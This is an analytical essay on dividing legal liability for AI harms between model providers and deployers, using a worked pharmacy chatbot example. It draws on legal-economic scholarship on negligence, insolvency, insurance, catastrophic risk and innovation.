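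Patent law gives more direct evidence that companies can avoid knowledge that might increase their liability. A court can award up to triple damages against a company that deliberately infringes a patent, and company representatives told the Federal Trade Commission for a 2003 report that they avoided reading competitors' patents for this reason. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported allegations from current and former Meta employees that company lawyers had tightened control over research on children's safety in virtual reality, screening, editing and sometimes blocking it, after a 2021 leak of internal studies caused Meta serious legal and political trouble. Meta denied suppressing research.

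Companies also behave very differently when the law lets them choose whether to look for misuse. American online services must report child sexual abuse material once they know of it, but need not search for it. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports and Meta made more than 30 million. The gap shows how little a duty to report achieves without a duty to search. It does not measure fear of liability, because the two companies' services differ and Apple had cited its users' privacy in deciding against a plan to scan their photos.

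However, some evidence suggests that the risk of liability need not deter disclosure. From 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals told patients about medical errors and offered compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits and other encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not explain the whole decline, but disclosure plainly did not cause a surge in lawsuits. AI companies have not stopped disclosing problems either. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI published a report on criminal misuse of its models and its estimate of suicidal conversations. Outsiders cannot tell from such publications, though, whether a company decided against running other tests.

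## Which division of liability prevents the most harm?

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so the way the law divides liability between a provider and a deployer affects how many accidents happen as well as who pays for them. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law on this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the law should minimize the total of the harm people suffer, the money they spend on avoiding it, and the cost of running the legal system.

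When one party acting alone could have prevented an accident, Calabresi would hold liable whoever could have done so most cheaply. In their survey of the economics of liability, Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain that people could in theory agree among themselves who bears the cost. But a chatbot's provider cannot bargain beforehand with everyone the chatbot might hurt, so a court has to decide instead. In Moffatt v. Air Canada the choice was easy, because the airline could clearly have prevented the harm most cheaply.

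Liability for scam tokens is harder to assign. The scammer could prevent the fraud most easily, but courts can rarely reach scammers. The next candidates to bear the loss are the operator of a trading website, who can remove a token, and the buyer, who can check who controls the pool. Holding the author of an immutable contract liable cannot stop new scams that use the contract, but it might make other authors more careful about what they release.

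### The pharmacy example in numbers

Often both companies can reduce the risk. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot might state a dangerous dose and cause $1,000,000 of harm. Training the model to look up doses would cost the provider $20,000, and having a pharmacist check the answers would cost the pharmacy $10,000. These figures are invented. The expected harm is the chance of the accident multiplied by $1,000,000.

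| Who takes a precaution | Cost of precautions | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Provider only | $20,000 | 6% | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Pharmacy only | $10,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| Both | $30,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $50,000 |

If the pharmacy alone is liable, it hires the pharmacist, because spending $10,000 cuts its expected liability from $100,000 to $50,000. The provider pays nothing, so it leaves the model alone, and the total cost is $60,000. If the provider alone is liable, it retrains the model, the pharmacy does nothing, and the total cost is $80,000. Making the cheaper avoider liable therefore gives the better of these two results, but not the best possible one.

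Now suppose that each company pays a fixed share of the harm. If the pharmacist is already checking answers, retraining the model cuts the chance of an accident from 5% to 2%, which prevents $30,000 of expected harm. Retraining costs $20,000, so it is worthwhile for the provider only if the provider bears at least two thirds of the harm. If the provider has already retrained the model, the pharmacist's checks prevent $40,000 of expected harm and cost $10,000, so they are worthwhile for the pharmacy only if it bears at least a quarter. Both companies therefore act if the provider's share is between two thirds and three quarters. At 70%, the provider saves $21,000 by spending $20,000, and the pharmacy saves $12,000 by spending $10,000. At 50%, the provider would save only $15,000 and would not retrain.

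That range is about eight percentage points wide. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the shares jurors assigned to parties they had rated equally usually differed by more than ten points, so a jury would hit the range mostly by luck. In reality companies also choose how much care to take, and Schäfer and Schönenberger show that any fixed division then leaves each of them too careless, because preventing harm reduces a company's own liability by only a fraction of that harm.

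The range is much wider when a single fix protects many customers. If ten pharmacies run similar chatbots on the same model, one round of retraining prevents $300,000 of expected harm, and the provider will pay for it even if it bears only 7% of the liability. Any provider share from 7% to 75% makes everybody act. So a modest share is enough to get the provider to correct faults in the model itself, even if juries set it imprecisely.

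The example assumes that both companies know the probabilities, that every injured patient sues and recovers in full, and that lawsuits cost nothing. If only half the patients sued, the provider's saving at a 70% share would fall from $21,000 to $10,500, and it would not retrain the model. Courts could correct this by doubling the damages, if they knew how many victims never sue. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends at least a dollar for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, paying out the remaining $20,000 of expected harm would cost another $20,000 in legal expenses. This would bring the total to $70,000, still less than the $100,000 that accidents cost when nobody takes care.

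### Negligence and contracts as substitutes for exact shares

A negligence rule can make both companies take precautions without an exact division of liability. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. By this test the provider is careless if it doesn't retrain, because retraining costs $20,000 and prevents $30,000 of harm, and the pharmacy is careless if it doesn't use the pharmacist. If only the provider is careless, it alone is liable and expects to pay $50,000, so it prefers to spend $20,000 on retraining. The pharmacy has an even stronger reason to act, because it would expect to pay $60,000 if it were the only careless party.

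The court then has to know which precautions were worth taking, which is difficult for a new technology. Schäfer and Schönenberger report that companies tend to spend too much on precautions when the legal standard is slightly uncertain, but can spend too little when it is very uncertain.

Under a negligence standard, neither company is liable once both are careful, so patients bear the remaining $20,000 of expected harm. The companies also ignore that $20,000 when they decide whether to offer the chatbot. If it earns them $40,000, they spend $30,000 on precautions and keep $10,000, although the total cost, including the harm to patients, is $50,000. Under strict liability they would not offer it. Shavell, an economist, adds that courts applying a negligence standard also find it hard to judge decisions about research and development. This is a good reason for strict liability where the harm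 that remains despite careful precautions is large, as it may be for the models that most worry Weil.

A contract could also lead both companies to act, even if only the pharmacy is liable. Retraining would save the pharmacy $30,000, so it could offer the provider $25,000 for the work, and each would gain $5,000. But the pharmacy would need a way to check that the provider had done the work, and a small customer usually has to accept standard terms. If ten pharmacies would benefit, each may wait for another to pay.

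*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) finds the same problem in a mathematical model of one provider serving several competing firms. Together, the firms may be willing to pay the provider for extra safety, but each negotiates its fee separately, so the payment never happens. The paper also finds that merely splitting existing liability between the provider and its customers changes neither safety nor profits, because the provider recovers its share through higher fees. That result assumes that each firm and the provider negotiate over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. That assumption fits a bank that bargains with OpenAI better than a pharmacy that clicks to accept the terms, so the legal division of liability matters more for the pharmacy.

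### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

People who want to regulate uses instead of models would put safety requirements on the deployer alone. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could reduce safety. In their model, a regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for the provider, the deployer or both. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue. The provider then builds the model to some level of safety, s₀, and the deployer raises it to a final level, s₁. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is proportional to s₁. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, which means that adding twice as much costs four times as much:

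- Provider's profit = δ·r·s₁ − c₀·s₀²
- Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)·r·s₁ − c₁·(s₁ − s₀)²

Here δ is the provider's fraction of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. Laufer and his colleagues work through a case in which r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1. The table applies their formulas to that case with the revenue split equally (δ = ½).

| Minimum safety level | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
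|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the deployer only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 for the provider, 1.00 for the deployer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In the second row, the provider knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 whatever the provider contributes. If the provider adds nothing, the deployer can still make a small profit by doing all the work. The provider therefore adds nothing, because it saves its whole cost and loses only half of a tiny fall in revenue. This makes the product less safe than it would be without the rule. A lower minimum does more damage in this case. At 0.38, the provider would still add nothing, and the product would be about a quarter less safe than with no rule.

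Laufer and colleagues prove that, whenever both companies receive some of the revenue, at least one minimum below the unregulated level backfires in this way. A minimum at or above that level cannot backfire in this way. The danger is greater when the provider takes more of the revenue.

Minimum levels for both companies can leave everybody better off, as the third row shows. The companies would not reach that result on their own, because once the provider had done its part, the deployer would earn more by adding less than it had promised. A rule that binds both makes the deployer's promise credible.

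The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the deployer can make up for anything the provider leaves out. A pharmacist who checks a model's answers can correct wrong doses, but no deployer can easily remove a hidden vulnerability from a hosted model. If a provider's neglect kept the product from ever meeting the standard, nobody could sell it, and the provider would have to take precautions itself.

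The second assumption is that customers notice safety and pay for it. If they do not, the companies would provide very little safety without a rule, and even a weak minimum would help.

Liability also differs from a minimum standard in that a liable deployer saves money each time it prevents an accident. Once it has met a minimum standard, a deployer gains from preventing further accidents only through sales. Negligence is closer to a minimum standard because a company that takes the required care owes nothing, so a court that required too little care could also leave deployers with little financial reason to prevent more accidents.

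Tsoy finds that a minimum standard for deployers never reduces total investment in safety, in a model where deployers lose money whenever an accident happens. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simpler cost assumptions and their omission of competition between deployers. Nobody has tested either model against data. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer writes that his team's model does not measure any existing law or show whether to use liability, audits or taxes. He compares the danger of a standard backfiring to a rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties and can relax their own checks.

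Lawmakers should therefore check for the risk of backfiring but not expect it. The two papers agree that requirements on the provider can raise safety and that a provider left alone may invest too little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* draws on Shavell's work to give a similar warning that any party without exposure to liability will underinvest. Europe currently has the opposite of the arrangement that can backfire, because the AI Act's duties for model providers took effect first.

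### Companies that cannot pay

Every division described so far assumes that the liable company can pay the full damages. Suppose that the pharmacy alone is liable but has only $100,000. Without a pharmacist, it expects to lose 10% of $100,000, or $10,000. With one, it pays $10,000 and still expects to lose 5% of $100,000, for a total of $15,000, so it takes no precaution. The provider does nothing either, and the total expected cost is $100,000, the same as if nobody were liable. A patient who suffers $1,000,000 of harm can recover at most $100,000.

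Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, proved that strict liability gives too little reason for care to anyone whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause, and none to the poorest. Negligence works better for companies with moderate assets, because a careful company escapes liability completely. If the pharmacy had $150,000, it would still not hire the pharmacist under strict liability, because that would cost $10,000 and save only $7,500 in expected damages. Under negligence it would hire the pharmacist, because that would save $15,000.

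The law can also make a richer party answer for a poorer one. If the provider and the pharmacy are jointly and severally liable, the provider may have to pay the $900,000 that the pharmacy cannot. The pharmacist's checks would then cut the provider's expected liability by $36,000, so the provider would gain by making them a condition of access, even if it had to lower its fee by $10,000 to cover them. With both precautions in place, the total falls to $50,000. The CFTC used this method in its letter to Phantom, which makes registered firms answer for an unregistered wallet company. The method requires a provider that can refuse access, so it would not work for an open-weight model.

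Nguyen and colleagues note that Nevada and Oregon generally hold each defendant in a negligence case liable only for its own share of the damages, but keep joint and several liability for certain environmental harms. They concede that extending joint and several liability to generative AI could burden small developers and deployers and slow them down. They think the stronger incentive to prevent and insure against harm would justify this burden, but they do not measure either effect.

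The small companies that most need liability insurance have the least reason to buy it. In one of Shavell's examples, an injurer has $30,000 and could cause $100,000 of harm, so seven tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim.

The law could require insurance or a minimum level of assets. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and to weaken it if they cannot. An insurer that can confirm the pharmacist's work might charge the pharmacy $50,000 with a pharmacist and $100,000 without one, and the pharmacy would hire one. If the insurer charged the same either way, the pharmacy would save $10,000 by not hiring one. Even at the lower premium, the pharmacy would pay $60,000 for the insurance and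 the pharmacist, which may be more than a small business's chatbot earns. Shavell accepts that such requirements can exclude people with few assets from worthwhile activities.

Insurers seem unsure whether they can judge AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. If insurers exclude such claims, a deployer with few assets cannot pay for serious harm or insure against it.

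*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that, once companies have to pay for the failures of the AI agents they deploy, they will compete on their capital and their ability to check the agents' work. Liability would then favour large companies. The paper also argues that even solvent companies would check too little, because each one's checking produces tools and knowledge that help the others.

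### Losses that no company could pay

Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has set special liability rules for nuclear accidents in the United States. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. This gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety, though the act also caps what they can owe.

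Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, looks to environmental and vaccine law for ways to handle harm with many contributors. The American vaccine scheme pays for certain injuries out of a tax on each dose, without a finding of fault. A similar tax on the use of AI would help victims when the wrongdoer is bankrupt or unknown. But a flat tax charges careful and careless providers the same rate, so it would prevent little harm unless the rate depended on a provider's safety record.

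It may be impossible to pay damages after a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Each would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whichever of them caused it, so even a very large loss cancels out when a company compares going first with waiting, and does not slow the race. Private liability would change this by putting a separate cost on the company that deploys. The paper argues that the payment must be due before the catastrophe, for example when a company deploys a system without independent safety certification. It borrows the idea from bonds that pay out when a cyber incident reaches a measurable threshold.

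A payment triggered by missing certification works much like a fine for breaking a safety rule, and it needs somebody competent to do the certifying. This fits Shavell's general comparison of liability and regulation. Liability costs little to administer until somebody is hurt, and it uses what victims already know, but unlike regulation it needs defendants with enough money to pay for the harm. For the few models that could cause losses larger than their maker's assets, dividing liability cannot prevent enough harm by itself, so regulators would have to require precautions before release.

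### The cost in lost innovation and openness

Liability can also stop useful products from appearing. The best measurement of this comes from the implant lawsuits against DuPont. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. After the suits made material suppliers wary, patenting of implants fell by about a third relative to other devices, while the suppliers' own patenting of materials did not change significantly. Liability for the supplier of a general material therefore hurt innovation among the companies that used it.

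The suppliers' withdrawal from the implant market is the strongest evidence that liability would make model providers withdraw. The suppliers earned little from implants, so they lost little by leaving. A model provider might likewise forbid medical uses rather than pay for the occasional disaster, and small medical companies would lose access. The comparison is weaker for ordinary uses, from which providers earn most of their money, and for hosted models, which providers can correct after release. A rule that spared careful suppliers would also have frightened the implant suppliers less, provided they could win their cases quickly, which DuPont did not.

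Other studies have mixed findings on whether liability discourages innovation. Schäfer and Schönenberger cite a finding that many manufacturers facing large judgments and high insurance premiums withdrew from their markets. But in a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with low or moderate liability costs did more research on new products as those costs rose. Liability reduced this research only when its costs were very high. Companies can respond to the threat of lawsuits by designing safer products, which is a form of innovation.

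Upstream liability can also make people downstream less careful. In 1994 Congress ended most liability for makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that planes became less likely to have an accident after passing that age, and that owners and pilots seemed to take more care. A pilot controls a flight much more than a patient controls a chatbot, so the result applies better to professional deployers than to the public. The finding supports leaving some of the loss with a deployer even when the provider is also at fault.

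No study appears to have measured how enforcement or liability has affected the work of crypto or AI developers. The research on Tornado Cash counted deposits and users, not programmers. Electric Capital, a venture capital firm, estimated that the American share of the world's crypto developers fell from 38% in 2015 to 19% in 2024. This estimate doesn't show that regulators caused the decline, though industry groups often blame them for such figures. The period begins years before the CFTC's protocol cases, and the share would also fall if the number of developers grew faster in other countries.

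The rest of the evidence is testimony and prediction. Commissioner Mersinger warned that the CFTC's cases would push developers abroad, and crypto companies and their lobbyists said the same. OpenAI argued in 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. These people know the industry, but most of them had money at stake, and nobody could test OpenAI's prediction because SB 1047 was vetoed.

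The fear is most plausible for free and open releases, which earn no fees. But protecting them completely could also lead to harm. In Tsoy's model, a firm that builds on an open-weight model generally makes a less safe product than one that buys access from a provider, because no provider is investing in further safety for all its customers. If the law made only providers of hosted models liable and they raised their fees, some deployers would switch to open models, and part of the harm would move to products that nobody upstream can correct.
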